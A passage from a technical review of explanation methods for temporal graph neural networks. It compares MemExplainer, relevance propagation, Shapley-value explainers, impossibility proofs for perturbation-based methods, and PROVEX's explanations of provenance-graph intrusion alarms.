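For example, a neuron with inputs 1, 2 and 3 and weights 1, 4 and 7 has the value 1 + 8 + 21 = 30, so the inputs receive 3%, 27% and 70% of its relevance. The shares add up to 100% at every neuron, so the total relevance stays the same as it is passed back. This conservation property is why the contributions of the events are supposed to sum to the logit.

The shares can become extreme when inputs nearly cancel. If two inputs contribute 1.0 and −0.9, the neuron's value is 0.1, and the rule assigns the first input 10 times the neuron's relevance and the second −9 times that relevance.

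A memory update needs one more rule, because it multiplies numbers that both come from the data. The recurrent unit computes

new memory = (1 − g) · old memory + g · candidate

where the candidate is a proposed new value, based mostly on the event's message, and the gate g is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of it to accept. Liu and colleagues give all the relevance to the old memory and the candidate and none to the gate, on the view that a gate controls the flow of information without being information itself. An event that matters mainly because it made the model forget something would therefore get little credit.

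In the paper's worked example, the node's old memory value is 0.1, the candidate is 0.075 and the gate is 0.537. The old memory accounts for 53% of the new value and the candidate for 47%. Once the candidate's share is divided among its inputs, the node's old memory has 60% of the relevance, the other node's memory has 25% and the event's features have 15%. The 85% assigned to memories still has to be traced further back.

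This makes the depth limit important. If every update divided relevance as in this example, more than 40% of it would still be in memories after five steps and would not be assigned to any event. The contributions sum to the logit only when the tree reaches the beginning of each node's history, where the memory is zero and takes no share. With a limit of 5, the tree is unlikely to reach that point for a busy node.

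### Why the largest contributions can mislead

The k events that best explain a prediction may not be the k with the largest contributions. Suppose five events contribute 3.0, 2.0, −1.5, −1.0 and −0.5, giving a logit of 2.0 and a probability of 0.88, and we want to explain the prediction with two of them. The two largest contributions sum to 5.0, which gives a probability of 0.99. The contributions of 3.0 and −1.0 sum to exactly 2.0, and those two events represent the prediction better, partly because they include some of the evidence against it.

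A further reason, according to Liu and colleagues, is that the sigmoid is not linear, so equal errors in the logit can change the probability by different amounts. They measure the error by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as they move apart. If the original logit is 2.0, a set that gives 1.0 has a divergence of 0.07, while one that gives 3.0 has a divergence of 0.04.

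MemExplainer therefore selects the set of a given size that minimises

−p · z + log(1 + eᶻ)

where p is the model's original probability and z is the sum of the selected contributions. The minimum is at the original logit, so this is the subset-sum problem again. (The paper prints the sigmoid in place of log(1 + eᶻ), but the derivation requires the logarithm. With the sigmoid, the formula would favour the largest contributions whenever p is above 0.25, which is what the selection step is meant to avoid.)

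The formula also assumes that the logit of a selected set equals the sum of its events' contributions. This is only an approximation, because the contributions are computed on the full history, and removing an event changes the memories that later events build on and the attention that other events receive.

### How well MemExplainer preserves predictions

Liu and colleagues tested MemExplainer on nine datasets. On Wikipedia, Reddit, Enron and UCI, the model predicts future links. On three others, it predicts a property of a node, such as the distribution of a country's trade or of a user's music choices across genres. The last two are videos of people exercising, which the model classifies by action. Each person is represented as a small graph of joints that changes from frame to frame.

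MemExplainer had a lower average error than T-GNNExplainer, TempME, GNNExplainer and PGExplainer on all nine. The table gives the average KL divergence (lower is better) for seven of them when the explanation keeps 2% of the events. The last three columns each show MemExplainer with one part left out.

| Dataset | MemExplainer | TempME | T-GNNExplainer | No memory tree | No topology tree | No selection step |
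|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.059 | 0.103 | 0.120 | 0.079 | 0.088 | 0.104 |
| Reddit | 0.164 | 0.341 | 0.494 | 0.359 | 0.583 | 0.285 |
| UCI | 0.060 | 0.083 | 0.095 | 0.080 | 0.071 | 0.072 |
| Enron | 0.073 | 0.138 | 0.204 | 0.177 | 0.120 | 0.146 |
| Trade | 0.153 | 0.165 | 0.203 | 0.155 | 0.171 | 0.181 |
| Music genres | 0.638 | 0.705 | 0.745 | 0.714 | 0.671 | 0.729 |
| Reddit communities | 0.682 | 1.090 | 1.732 | 0.850 | 0.858 | 0.979 |

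The column without the memory tree is the best evidence on whether tracing the memory matters. It clearly matters on Enron and Reddit, where MemExplainer is worse than TempME without the tree and about twice as good with it. On Wikipedia, more than half of the improvement over TempME remains without the tree, so that part must come from elsewhere in the method. On the trade data, the tree makes almost no difference.

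The errors vary widely between predictions. On Wikipedia, the standard deviation is 0.113, about twice the mean, so some errors must be much larger than average. When Liu and colleagues compared MemExplainer with the runner-up for each dataset and explanation size, the difference in KL divergence was statistically significant in 77% of cases.

Longer explanations don't always help. On Wikipedia the error is 0.059 with 2% of the events and 0.060 with 10%. With five times as many events to combine, it should be easier to find a set with the right sum, so the remaining error probably comes from treating the logit as a sum. Tracing the memory further back also has mixed effects. On the trade and genre data, the error falls and then rises as the depth goes from 2 to 10, while shallow trees work better on Enron and UCI. Liu and colleagues think the larger number of candidates makes selection harder.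 That can be part of the reason if their solver is approximate, but a larger pool never makes the best available sum worse.

In the videos, MemExplainer spread its selection over many frames and picked out the body parts used in the action, such as the hip, knee and ankle for running. T-GNNExplainer and the two static methods tended to select most of the skeleton in a single frame. An explanation took at most six seconds at a depth of 10.

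### Credit for what passes through an event

Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026) also apply relevance propagation to TGN, but they count an event's contribution differently. MemExplainer credits an event with the relevance that reaches its own features and age. Some events matter because of what they pass on. For example, when a sick person meets a healthy one, the record of the meeting may contain nothing unusual, and the important information is in the model's memory of the sick person.

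Xiong and colleagues therefore follow walks, which are paths through the network with one neuron in each layer. An event's score is the total relevance of all walks that pass through either of the two messages it generates, plus those that reach its features in the embedding stage. In the worked example above, the event's features received 15% of the relevance, but 43% passed through its message, because the message also carries both nodes' memories. The scores no longer sum to the logit, because a walk that passes through the messages of three successive events counts towards all three.

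They tested this on two kinds of simulated data with known explanations. In the first, a disease spreads among 500 people, with 20 meetings at each time step. If one person is sick and the other isn't, infection occurs with a probability of 0.1 when both wear masks and 0.9 otherwise. TGN predicted who was infected with 81.6% accuracy, close to the best possible 84%. An explainer should recover the chain of meetings that leads from an initially infected person to the target.

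The second dataset imitates a social network with groups of malicious users. A group counts as an attacker if six links appear in the shape of a house within seven time steps. The model detects with 99% accuracy whether a graph contains such a group. The scores below are averages over explanation sizes, and higher is better.

| Method | Infection chains recovered | Attackers, precision | Attackers, recall |
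|---|---|---|---|
| Messages and features | 0.844 | 0.874 | 0.535 |
| Features only | 0.563 | 0.726 | 0.415 |
| Embedding stage only | 0.104 | – | – |
| Deleting one event at a time | 0.352 | 0.714 | 0.450 |
| T-GNNExplainer | 0.055 | 0.237 | 0.142 |
| T-GNNExplainer, memory included | 0.021 | 0.265 | 0.171 |

The low score for the embedding stage alone confirms that an explainer for this model has to examine the memory. But that wasn't enough for T-GNNExplainer, whose adapted version recovered even fewer infection chains. Its tree search starts from 25 events by default, and Xiong and colleagues found that the original version did just as badly from other starting sets.

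The second row, "features only", is close to how MemExplainer credits events. The gap between 0.563 and 0.844 therefore suggests that MemExplainer may miss events that mainly pass information on, although neither paper tests the other's method and the two methods use somewhat different propagation rules.

The attacker data also contain a realistic case of redundancy. When a graph has two attackers, deleting one attacker's events shouldn't change the prediction, because the other attacker is still there. Deletion often failed to find the relevant links in these graphs, but it did about as well as the new method when there was only one attacker. Relevance propagation can mark both attackers in a single backward pass because it never removes either.

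Scoring each event separately can still miss part of a chain. In one infection, person 1 met person 482 at time 5, 482 met 226 at time 39, and 226 met the target at time 77. One of these three meetings received a negative score. Xiong and colleagues then computed a joint score for sets of three events, counting only the walks that pass through messages of all three. The true chain scored highest, at 1.13, and the next set scored 0.73. The total relevance is set to 1, but a set can exceed this because others are negative. Joint scores are more useful than a ranked list of events to an investigator who needs a sequence of steps, though the number of possible sets grows quickly with their size.

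### A political event and the cost of deletion

The real dataset, ICEWS18, records 468,558 political events from January to October 2018, each labeled with one of 256 types, such as "threaten" or "consult". The model predicts the type of an event between two parties and is right about a third of the time. In the main example, it correctly predicts that on 22 March the United Nations will make an appeal or request to Poland's legislature. Xiong and colleagues link this to an appeal against a bill to prohibit abortion.

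The ten events their method ranks highest include protests by Polish citizens against the legislature 67 and 69 days earlier, and an accusation by the European Commission 71 days earlier. All ten of T-GNNExplainer's events involve the United Nations, happened in the two preceding days and have nothing to do with Poland. The first list certainly makes a better story, but it is harder to tell whether it describes the model better, since no correct explanation is available to compare it with.

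Four of the ten top events concern the United Nations' dealings elsewhere, for instance with Myanmar and Congo. All four happened exactly 80 days earlier, on 1 January, and may rank high because that is the first day in the dataset. If memories start at zero, as in the original TGN, the old memory receives no relevance at a node's first update, so all the relevance traced back that far must pass through the first day's messages.

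A broader test used 50 correct predictions. The method scored 0.098 when the top-ranked events were removed, compared with 0.003 for Grad×Input, which multiplies each input by the gradient of the output, and −0.021 for T-GNNExplainer. When the top-ranked events were instead added one by one, Grad×Input scored higher than the method, at 0.198 compared with 0.173.

The most direct check is to remove each past event in turn and rerun the model, including its memory. Xiong and colleagues estimate that this would take about 57 days for one explanation on ICEWS18, with some 160,000 earlier events at 30 seconds per run. Their own method took about 20 minutes on the whole graph. The estimate assumes the simplest form of deletion. Restarting from a copy of the memory saved just before each deleted event would shorten the runs, and events that can't reach the target could be skipped. On the small attacker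 graphs, with around 50 events, deletion took one second and relevance propagation took 3.5, so the reason to avoid deletion there is redundancy, not running time.

### Shapley values for events

*Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values*, by Sussek and Heindorf, divides the prediction by another principle. An event's Shapley value is the average change in the model's output when the event joins a set of other events, over all the orders in which the events could join:

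φₑ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · ( f(S with e) − f(S) )

where n is the number of events and the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain e.

In the four-event example, event a adds 3 to the logit if it joins before b and nothing if it joins after, because the two are redundant. Event a comes before b in half of the orders, so its Shapley value is 1.5, and so is b's. Event c always adds 0.4 and d always subtracts 0.4. The four values sum to 3.0, the difference between the logit on the full history (2.0) and the logit with no history (−1.0). LRP as MemExplainer uses it has no such baseline, so it divides the logit of 2.0 rather than the difference of 3.0.

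The Shapley values correctly rank a and b above c, whereas deleting one event at a time does not. But they don't show that either a or b alone would be enough. Suppose a second model is the same except that it adds 3 only if both a and b are present. In that model, a adds 3 only if it joins after b, which again happens in half of the orders, so its Shapley value is unchanged.

| | Either event is enough | Both events are needed |
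|---|---|---|
| Shapley values of a and b | 1.5 and 1.5 | 1.5 and 1.5 |
| Logit with only a | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Logit with only a removed | 2.0 | −1.0 |

The two models have identical Shapley values but opposite answers to the questions an investigator would care about most. Adding a's value to the baseline suggests a logit of 0.5 for a alone, which is wrong for both models, and MemExplainer's selection step relies on the same kind of sum. Running the model once with only a and once without it answers the investigator's questions.

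Sussek and Heindorf estimate the values with KernelSHAP, which runs the model on a sample of sets and fits a weighted linear model to the results. It needs no training and took about 1.8 seconds per explanation on Wikipedia, compared with 1.1 seconds for a trained TempME and 110 for T-GNNExplainer.

#### The average event

Sampling sets of events at random often leaves events disconnected from the target. Sussek and Heindorf therefore keep every link and replace an absent event with an average event between the same two nodes. The replacement event's feature vector is the mean of all feature vectors, and its age is the mean time between consecutive events. They also set the features of the source node to zero.

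This changes what "absent" means, because the model still receives as input the fact that u and v interacted. If its prediction depends only on whether a user has edited the page before, replacing a and b doesn't change that, and both could receive a Shapley value near zero. The age may also be a problem. Wikipedia's roughly 157,000 edits were made within a month, so if the mean covers the whole stream, it is about 16 seconds, and an "absent" edit would look like one the user has just made.

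The experiments compare two ways of removing events, deleting them and replacing them with an average event, although the Shapley values are computed with replacement. Error is the distance between the original probability and the probability based on the chosen events, averaged over all explanation sizes. On Wikipedia, the method's error was 0.048 with deletion and 0.027 with replacement, compared with 0.056 and 0.041 for TempME and 0.130 and 0.086 for T-GNNExplainer. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the older methods, because Sussek and Heindorf had to reconstruct part of TempME's incomplete public code and ran T-GNNExplainer without its navigator and with only 20 randomly chosen candidates.

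They also tested a TGN on the MOOC data, where their error was 0.074, compared with 0.140 for TempME. But they define masking only for events in the neighbourhood of the target and don't describe what happens to the memory. If the memory stays fixed, these Shapley values divide up only the influence that events have through the direct route, and the problem that MemExplainer addresses remains.

### From events to their features

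An event can matter because of its content, its timing or the node it leads to. Sussek and Heindorf separate these effects with Owen values, a version of Shapley values for players that belong to groups. The event is the group, and its players are its individual features, its timestamp and its source node. The players' Owen values always sum to the event's Shapley value, which isn't guaranteed for ordinary Shapley values computed for all the features at once.

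Suppose event a has a Shapley value of 1.5 when its content and timing are both real, 0.9 when only its content is real and its timing is average, 0.2 when only its timing is real, and 0 when neither is. Content adds 0.9 if it joins first and 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.3 if it joins second. Its Owen value is the average of the two, 1.1. The same calculation gives timing 0.4.

The calculation takes about 50 seconds per event because every version of the event needs its own estimate of a Shapley value. Sussek and Heindorf ran it only for the three most important events in each explanation.

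#### The timestamp that leaked

Using Owen values, they found a fault in a commonly used implementation of TGAT. They had built an artificial dataset in which the model must predict the current time t (1 to 50) from the events around two nodes, A and B. All features are zero, and the gap between successive events is always 1. TGAT's time encoding contains only gaps, so the model should not have been able to determine t. Yet it predicted t accurately, even on test data.

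The event-level explanation gave a high score to an event between B and a node H, which had no earlier events. The Owen values assigned most of this score to H's node features. Those features were all zero, so information had to be reaching H from somewhere else.

The source, found by inspecting the code, is the dummy events that the implementation adds when a node has fewer past events than the model expects. These dummy events have zero features, a timestamp of 0, and very low attention scores, which normally make their weights negligible. But attention weights depend only on the differences between scores and always sum to one, so if all 20 places are empty, each dummy event gets a weight of 1/20. The model then encodes the gap between the dummy's timestamp of 0 and the time of H's event, t − 1, which reveals the absolute time.

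The explainer showed where something was wrong, but people still had to read the code to find out what. This use is more convincing than a higher fidelity score because people can check the finding without trusting the explainer.

The fault also affects explainers that delete events. Chen and Ying had already seen fidelity drop sharply for very short explanations. Sussek and Heindorf found the same drop on Wikipedia and attribute it to nodes that lose all their neighbours in the second layer, which makes the model read the dummy events. The drop disappears when average events replace the deleted ones, and it doesn't occur in single-layer models. In a two-layer TGAT with this fault, a short explanation can therefore score badly even if it contains the right events.

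## What the published scores can and cannot show

Scores from different papers are hard to compare, partly because of faults like this one, but also because the explainers need different kinds of access to the model and don't all answer the same question.

| Explainer | Access to the TGNN | Training | Time per explanation | Kind of explanation | Node memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-GNNExplainer | outputs; attention weights for the navigator | navigator | 27–110 s | factual | held fixed |
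| TempME | outputs and gradients | selector network | 0.1–1.1 s | factual | held fixed |
| GRExplainer | outputs and gradients | new network for each prediction | 9–37 s | factual in aim | no separate treatment |
| TGIB, ST-TGExplainer | part of the model | whole model | almost nothing extra | factual | not applicable |
| CoDy | outputs | none | 35–125 s | counterfactual | defines removal on the whole history |
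| TemGX | outputs | none | 8–13 s | counterfactual | unclear |
| Sussek and Heindorf | outputs | none | 1.8 s | Shapley values | unclear |
| MemExplainer | weights and activations | none | up to 6 s | contributions, then a factual set | traced back a few updates |
| Xiong and colleagues | weights and activations | none | 3.5 s to 20 min | contributions | traced to the start |

Someone who can query a model but not inspect its internals can use CoDy or Shapley values but not MemExplainer. T-GNNExplainer falls in between. Sussek and Heindorf point out that its navigator relies on attention weights, so a TGNN without attention needs a substitute, such as choosing deletions at random.

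The times are only a rough guide, because they come from different computers, datasets and implementations. Even for the same model and dataset, TGAT on Wikipedia, two papers report times that differ by a factor of about four for T-GNNExplainer and eight for TempME. The range for GRExplainer assumes that each of its published totals, which run from 885 to 3,717 seconds, covers the 100 predictions in its experiments.

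### The same explainer with opposite scores

*GRExplainer* tested T-GNNExplainer with the code that Ghasemi and colleagues used for their reproduction, and so did Sussek and Heindorf. The two papers' fidelity scores still differ, in one case in sign. In the table, "Best" is the highest score at any explanation size, and the other columns give areas under the curve.

| Model and dataset | *GRExplainer*, best | *GRExplainer*, area | Sussek and Heindorf, events deleted | Sussek and Heindorf, events averaged |
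|---|---|---|---|---|
| TGAT, Reddit | −0.066 | −1.738 | −2.133 | −1.702 |
| TGAT, Wikipedia | −0.034 | −0.992 | 0.764 | 3.698 |
| TGAT, MOOC | −0.029 | −0.590 | −1.232 | 0.768 |
| TGN, Reddit | −0.142 | −2.653 | – | – |
| TGN, Wikipedia | −0.122 | −0.696 | – | – |
| TGN, MOOC | 0.005 | −1.123 | −1.007 | −1.408 |

The main result reported by Xia and colleagues, a gain of up to about 50%, does not belong in this table because it is a ratio of two areas.

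Different definitions account for some of the disagreement. Sussek and Heindorf's columns use signed fidelity in logits for the events that the explainer keeps. *GRExplainer* defines its score as the fall in the model's output after removing the explanation, and describes this as a change in probability. But an area of −2.653 over a sparsity range of length at most 1 requires an average score of −2.653 or lower, and two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so at least some of these scores must be in logits.

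These scores also fit the stated definition poorly. Under that definition, removing T-GNNExplainer's events would have made TGN much more confident on Reddit. A strongly negative area with a best score near zero looks more like a score for kept events, because keeping a few events weakens the prediction and keeping nearly all of them restores it. The pseudo-code in *GRExplainer* also feeds the explanation itself into the model during training, not the events left after removing it. If the table reports scores for kept events, the two papers roughly agree for TGAT on Reddit and for TGN on MOOC. GRExplainer's own best score of 1.777 would then mean that its events made the model more confident than the full history did.

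This reading doesn't resolve the difference on Wikipedia, where several other things also changed. Sussek and Heindorf's version of T-GNNExplainer had 20 candidate events and left all others in place. Its smallest explanations therefore contained more than about 80% of the events, and the curve is flat below that point. Such a score provides little evidence about explanations short enough to read. The two teams also trained their own TGNNs and chose different predictions to explain, so nobody can tell from the tables which difference reversed the sign.

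Sussek and Heindorf's results show that changing only the metric can reverse a ranking. On the Wikipedia dataset with events deleted, T-GNNExplainer had the highest signed score of the four explainers they compared, but also the largest absolute error, more than twice that of any other. On MOOC with TGAT, replacing absent events with average ones instead of deleting them moved T-GNNExplainer from last place to first on the signed score, but it was last on absolute error with both methods.

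A baseline can also overlap with the method it is compared with. According to the code page of Hamar and colleagues, the PGExplainer baseline and one of the navigators compute their scores in the same way and differ only in their role. If T-GNNExplainer uses that navigator, comparing it with PGExplainer measures what the tree search adds to the navigator, which is useful but isn't a comparison of two independent methods. Hamar and colleagues also wrote a navigator that strictly follows the description in the original paper, which suggests that the original code didn't.

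### Histories unlike any in the training data

A low fidelity score doesn't necessarily show that the explainer chose the wrong events. Suppose a page received 200 edits yesterday and an explanation keeps three of them. During training, the model processed busy pages with full histories and new pages with short ones, but hardly ever a busy page with only three scattered edits. Its output on those three edits may depend on how unusual the input is as well as on what the edits contain.

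Random sets of events can also be impossible as histories, since a set might contain a reply without the message it answers. Sussek and Heindorf acknowledge that their method assumes events can change independently of one another, which isn't strictly true. Using average events keeps the number of edits at 200, but 197 of them are then identical, and the model has probably never processed a history like that either.

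Short histories aren't always unfamiliar to a TGNN, though, because every node starts with no past events and the model has to make some predictions from two or three. Unfamiliar inputs are also more of a problem for factual tests than for counterfactual ones. A factual test removes almost the whole history, whereas a counterfactual test may remove four events out of 64 and leave an input close to a real one. Concern about unfamiliar inputs is therefore a reason to trust the counterfactual test more.

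One check is to see whether a conclusion holds under two definitions of an absent event. In Sussek and Heindorf's experiments on the three real datasets, the absolute error depended heavily on the definition. For TempME with TGN on MOOC, it was 0.14 when absent events were deleted and 0.25 when they were replaced with average events. But in all eight comparisons, one of the two Shapley-based methods came first and T-GNNExplainer came last. Unfamiliar inputs are therefore unlikely to explain that ranking, though the limit of 20 candidates may.

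*Self-Explainable Temporal Graph Networks based on Graph Information Bottleneck* offers a different solution. Its model, TGIB, learns to predict from selected events, so it receives reduced histories throughout training. One could also continue training an ordinary TGNN on randomly pruned histories. Both approaches produce a new model, which can't be used to explain the old one's decisions.

### Searching for the score itself

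A search method can run the model on hundreds of sets of past events and return the one with the best score. If the evaluation uses the same score, the search has an advantage over methods that propose a single set.

Suppose 300 sets of past events are equally good explanations. For each set, the model gives the original logit plus a small deviation caused by its quirks, with a standard deviation of 0.1 across sets. A method that picks one set at random is off by 0.08 on average. A search that tries all 300 and keeps the closest is off by about 0.0004, although its choice is no more informative. If the search used signed fidelity instead, it would choose a set that overshoots the original logit by almost 0.3.

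Using search this way doesn't seem to be cheating. The explanation is about the model, quirks included, and the set that the search returns does produce that logit. Fidelity to one prediction has no hidden test set on which the result could fail. But a reader usually wants to learn which events matter, and for that purpose a difference between 0.08 and 0.0004 may mean nothing.

*GRExplainer* shows how closely tuning and evaluation can overlap. Training stops when AUFSC, one of the two accuracy metrics in the results, hasn't improved for ten rounds. The paper also tests how two loss-function settings affect fidelity, and the best values depend on the model and dataset. The weight on the difference between the predictions works best at around 10 for TGAT on MOOC, 100 for TGAT on Reddit, and 1,000 for TGN on Wikipedia. The "best" score is then the maximum over explanation sizes. A baseline with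 default settings doesn't get the same advantage, although this doesn't make the results wrong.

A fairer test would use a score that the explainer didn't optimise. One could delete events during the search but replace them with average events during evaluation, or search for a sufficient set and then measure how the prediction changes when that set is removed. One could also evaluate the explanation on a second TGNN with the same architecture but different random starting weights. If the fidelity disappears on the second model, the explanation may depend on a quirk of the first, although two models can also legitimately rely on different events.

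### The missing answer key

Real datasets don't come with correct explanations. In synthetic datasets, the rule that generated the events serves as the correct explanation, but the TGNN may not have learned that rule. *On the Limit of Explaining Black-box Temporal Graph Neural Networks* (Vu and Thai, 2022) cites this mismatch between the supposed ground truth and the network as a known pitfall.

With the TGAT padding fault, for example, the true explanation was the dummy events. It would have counted as an error under an answer key based on how Sussek and Heindorf designed their data, and an answer key made up only of real events couldn't have contained it. With deletion, explanations made of whole events had average errors of 6.2 for the Shapley method, 15.8 for T-GNNExplainer and 17.4 for TempME. The method that selected individual features had an error of 0.27.

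Synthetic tests are more convincing when the model comes close to the best possible accuracy, as it did on Xiong and colleagues' infection data. They are even more convincing when the architecture allows the model to solve the task in only one way. The 2023 version of Vu and Thai's *Limitations of Perturbation-based Explanation Methods for Temporal Graph Neural Networks* includes such a task. Six nodes form a ring, and the model has to pass a signal from one node to the nodes two steps away. The model has only two layers, so the signal can't take the longer path around the ring, and the two edges on the shorter path must be the explanation.

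A simple method that ranks edges by how much the output changes when each is removed found all the correct edges and no incorrect ones. When GNNExplainer could change only node features, it returned every correct edge but also half of the incorrect ones. When it could change both features and edges, it returned half of the correct edges and a quarter of the incorrect ones.

### What changing the input cannot reveal

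Knowing a model's output for every input doesn't establish how the model computes it. Vu and Thai prove this for explainers that change a TGNN's input and observe only its output. Their proof uses two models that give the same output after every change the explainer may make but compute it differently. The explainer must give the same explanation for both models, so it is wrong about at least one.

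The models Vu and Thai study work in time steps on a fixed graph. At each step, every node receives a new input, and the model carries some information over to the next step. They define the correct explanation as the smallest dynamic Bayesian network (a diagram of which variables depend on which others over time) that accounts for all the messages between nodes. They assume in their proofs that such a network exists and that no input exceeds a bound K.

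#### Two routes round a square

The proof for explainers that change only node features uses a square with nodes 1, 2, 3 and 4. The model has to output, at node 1, the largest positive input that node 3 has received so far. The signal can travel through node 2 or node 4. Node j sends the message

max(0, hⱼ − sⱼ)

where hⱼ is the signal it holds and sⱼ is a constant. With sⱼ = 0 it passes the signal on, and with sⱼ = K it stays silent as long as the signal is no larger than K. One model silences node 4 and the other silences node 2. Their outputs are the same for all inputs up to K, so an explainer has to treat nodes 2 and 4 alike. If it includes both, one is a false positive, and if it leaves out both, it misses the real route.

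#### A contribution hidden behind another node

Deleting edges would reveal the silent node in the square, but deletion can also miss a node that a model uses. For example, on a line of nodes 1–2–3, one model's output at node 1 is the larger of the inputs at nodes 2 and 3, which are 7 and 4. A second model ignores node 3 and outputs the input at node 2. Both models output 7 on the full graph, 7 without the edge between nodes 2 and 3, and 0 without the edge between nodes 1 and 2. To find out whether a model uses node 3, one would have to lower the input at node 2 below 4 while keeping the path through it open, which edge deletion can't do.

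The same problem can arise in TGAT, where deleting an event also cuts off the earlier events that the model reaches through it. This is a reason to replace the event with an average event instead, which changes its content but keeps the path to the earlier events.

#### Where the model stores the past

The proof for explainers that change both features and edges concerns time. On the same line of nodes, node 1 must output the largest input that node 3 has received. One model stores the maximum at node 1. The other stores it at node 3 and sends it again at every step. Suppose node 3 receives 5 and then 2, and an explainer can remove the edge between nodes 2 and 3:

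| Edge removed | Maximum stored at node 1 | Maximum stored at node 3 |
|---|---|---|
| never | 5 | 5 |
| at both steps | 0 | 0 |
| at the second step only | 5 | 0 |

The explainers that Vu and Thai consider remove an edge from the fixed graph, so it disappears at every step. These explainers can't produce the last row, the only one in which the models differ. Vu and Thai point this out and suggest that explainers should be able to remove an edge at some steps and not others.

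#### How far the proofs reach

T-GNNExplainer, CoDy and similar methods already remove events at particular times, so the proof about storage doesn't apply to them as it stands. Vu and Thai name T-GCN, a network for forecasting traffic, among the models their results cover, but they don't name TGAT or TGN. The underlying argument is more general, though. If two TGNNs give the same output for every possible history, no method that uses only outputs can determine whether an event acted through the memory or through the sampled neighbours. Relevance propagation can do better in principle because it uses the messages inside the network. In the square, the silent node sends a message of zero and would receive no relevance for it.

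The proofs also show only that misleading models exist. For any bound K and any explainer of the given type, one can construct a TGNN on which it fails, but the TGNN someone wants to explain may not be one of these. Vu and Thai write that explanation failures can occur frequently, and support this with road traffic data from Shenzhen and Los Angeles. For each city, they assembled two models from separately trained layers so that both always predict the same speeds but pass information through time differently. This makes it more plausible that trained networks can have the problem, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training leads to it.

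How much the result matters depends on what someone wants from an explanation. Someone who wants to know whether the alarm would have gone off without a certain event can remove the event and run the model again, and the proofs give no reason to doubt the answer. But finding out how the evidence passed through the model requires looking inside it.

### Snapshot models and human readers

An explainer for a snapshot model may choose the right link but assign it to the wrong interval, and a metric that only counts links would miss the mistake. In *Evaluating Explainability Techniques on Discrete-Time Graph Neural Networks* (2025), Dileo, Zignani and Gaito propose a framework that includes metrics for the temporal side of an explanation, training and evaluation settings that reflect how the graph changes, and baselines and models for snapshot data. They judge explainers by the trade-off between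 fidelity, efficiency and human-readability, so the best choice depends on how much each matters to the user. The results don't carry over directly to TGAT or TGN, whose explainers choose individual events.

Readability is the hardest of the three to measure with a formula. *GRExplainer* claims to be user-friendly because its explanations are connected and users don't have to know the model's parameters or choose an explanation size. It scores connectedness as the logarithm of a measure based on Chen and Ying's, so the scores are negative. It narrowly beats T-GNNExplainer, by about 1% before taking the logarithm, assuming a natural one. A reader is unlikely to notice that difference. The other evidence is a set of drawings of the explanations, which the paper's own authors interpret.

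None of the experiments described so far measured whether explanations helped people understand the model better. The closest thing to a practical test is the discovery of the padding fault, but the people using the explainer had built it themselves. A proper study could show participants an explanation and ask them to predict what the model would output if a particular event were removed. A control group should see the same number of recent events, chosen without an explainer, because a short list of recent activity may be helpful on its own.

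## PROVEX and the explanation of alarms from computer audit logs

Security analysts could use such explanations at work. *Cutting the Fuse* (Wu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that a typical company's security team may receive over 17,000 alerts a week, more than half of them false. Each alert refers to a log that can contain millions of events. The log is already a temporal graph, so an explanation made of past events is a list of log entries, which the analyst can look up.

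### From an audit log to an alarm

A program reads a file or opens a network connection by making a system call to the operating system, which can log each call. A provenance graph is built from this log. In *KAIROS* (Cheng, Lv and colleagues, 2023), the graph's nodes are processes, files and sockets (the endpoints of network connections). Each event has a time and one of nine types, such as "read", "write", "execute" or "send".

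The main example in PROVEX comes from a simulated attack staged by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The attacker breaks in through a flaw in the Firefox browser, saves a malicious program to disk and runs it with full administrative rights. That program downloads a second one, which downloads a third. A few days later, the attacker uses the second program to inject code into the mail process, which then scans the network. The log has 32.4 million events, of which about 3,119 belong to the attack.

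The detector, KAIROS, is built on TGN. After an event occurs, KAIROS predicts its type from the history of the two nodes, rather than predicting beforehand whether the event will occur. If it assigns probability p to the observed type, the event's reconstruction error is −log p. KAIROS is trained only on normal activity, so a large error means that the event is unusual for that process or file.

Unusual events are common, so a single large error doesn't raise an alarm. KAIROS divides time into 15-minute windows and sets a threshold for each at 1.5 standard deviations above the mean error. A node is suspicious if it takes part in an event above the threshold and also rarely appears in normal activity. KAIROS puts windows that share a suspicious node in the same queue. Each window's score is the average of its errors above the threshold, and the queue's score is the product of its windows'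 scores. KAIROS raises an alarm if the queue's score exceeds a limit set using normal data.

Multiplying the scores gives higher totals to slow attacks that return to the same nodes. Five linked windows with a score of 6 each give 7,776, while one very unusual window with a score of 12 gives 12. An alarm therefore depends on how the windows are linked as well as on the neural network. If the node that links the second window to the third were no longer suspicious, the queue could split into two with scores of 36 and 216, although no window's score had changed. An explanation of one event's error doesn't cover these links.

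KAIROS flagged every window that contained attack activity in all eight datasets tested, with 0 to 16 false alarms per dataset. It reduces the flagged windows to a small summary graph of closely connected events with large errors. For the Firefox attack, this graph had about 30 events and matched DARPA's description almost perfectly. The summary graph shows the analyst what happened but not which earlier events led the model to score it as unusual.

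### Three explainers in PROVEX

*PROVEX* (Dhanuka and Rastogi, 2025) adds this second kind of explanation to KAIROS without changing the detector. For each flagged window, PROVEX takes the 25 events with the largest errors and up to 20 nodes with the largest total error. It then applies three explainers, each of which assigns past events a weight between 0 and 1.

GraphMask explains the window as a whole. For each of the 25 events, it looks for a small set of past events that preserves the event's reconstruction error, and PROVEX combines the results into one ranking. GNNExplainer explains single events that involve a suspicious node.

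VA-TGExplainer, the third, is Dhanuka and Rastogi's own variant. They observed that ordinary masks could change with the random starting point, especially when several past events carried the same information. VA-TGExplainer therefore learns a range of weights for each past event:

m = σ(μ + s · ε)

where σ is the sigmoid function, ε is a random draw from a standard normal distribution, and the explainer learns the centre μ and the spread s. With μ = 2 and s = 0.5, the weight is usually between 0.82 and 0.92, so the event seems reliably important. With μ = 0 and s = 2, it is usually anywhere between 0.12 and 0.88.

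A weight near 0.5 is hard to interpret, though. The training objective pulls μ towards 0 and s towards 1 unless other values fit the data better. A past event with no effect on the prediction can therefore get such a weight, which counts as a "moderate" contribution under PROVEX's own rule of thumb. (A separate penalty lowers weights, but only the highest ones.) Dhanuka and Rastogi also hope that two interchangeable events will both get medium weights. But the random draws are independent, so the weights can't show that one event matters only when the other is missing.

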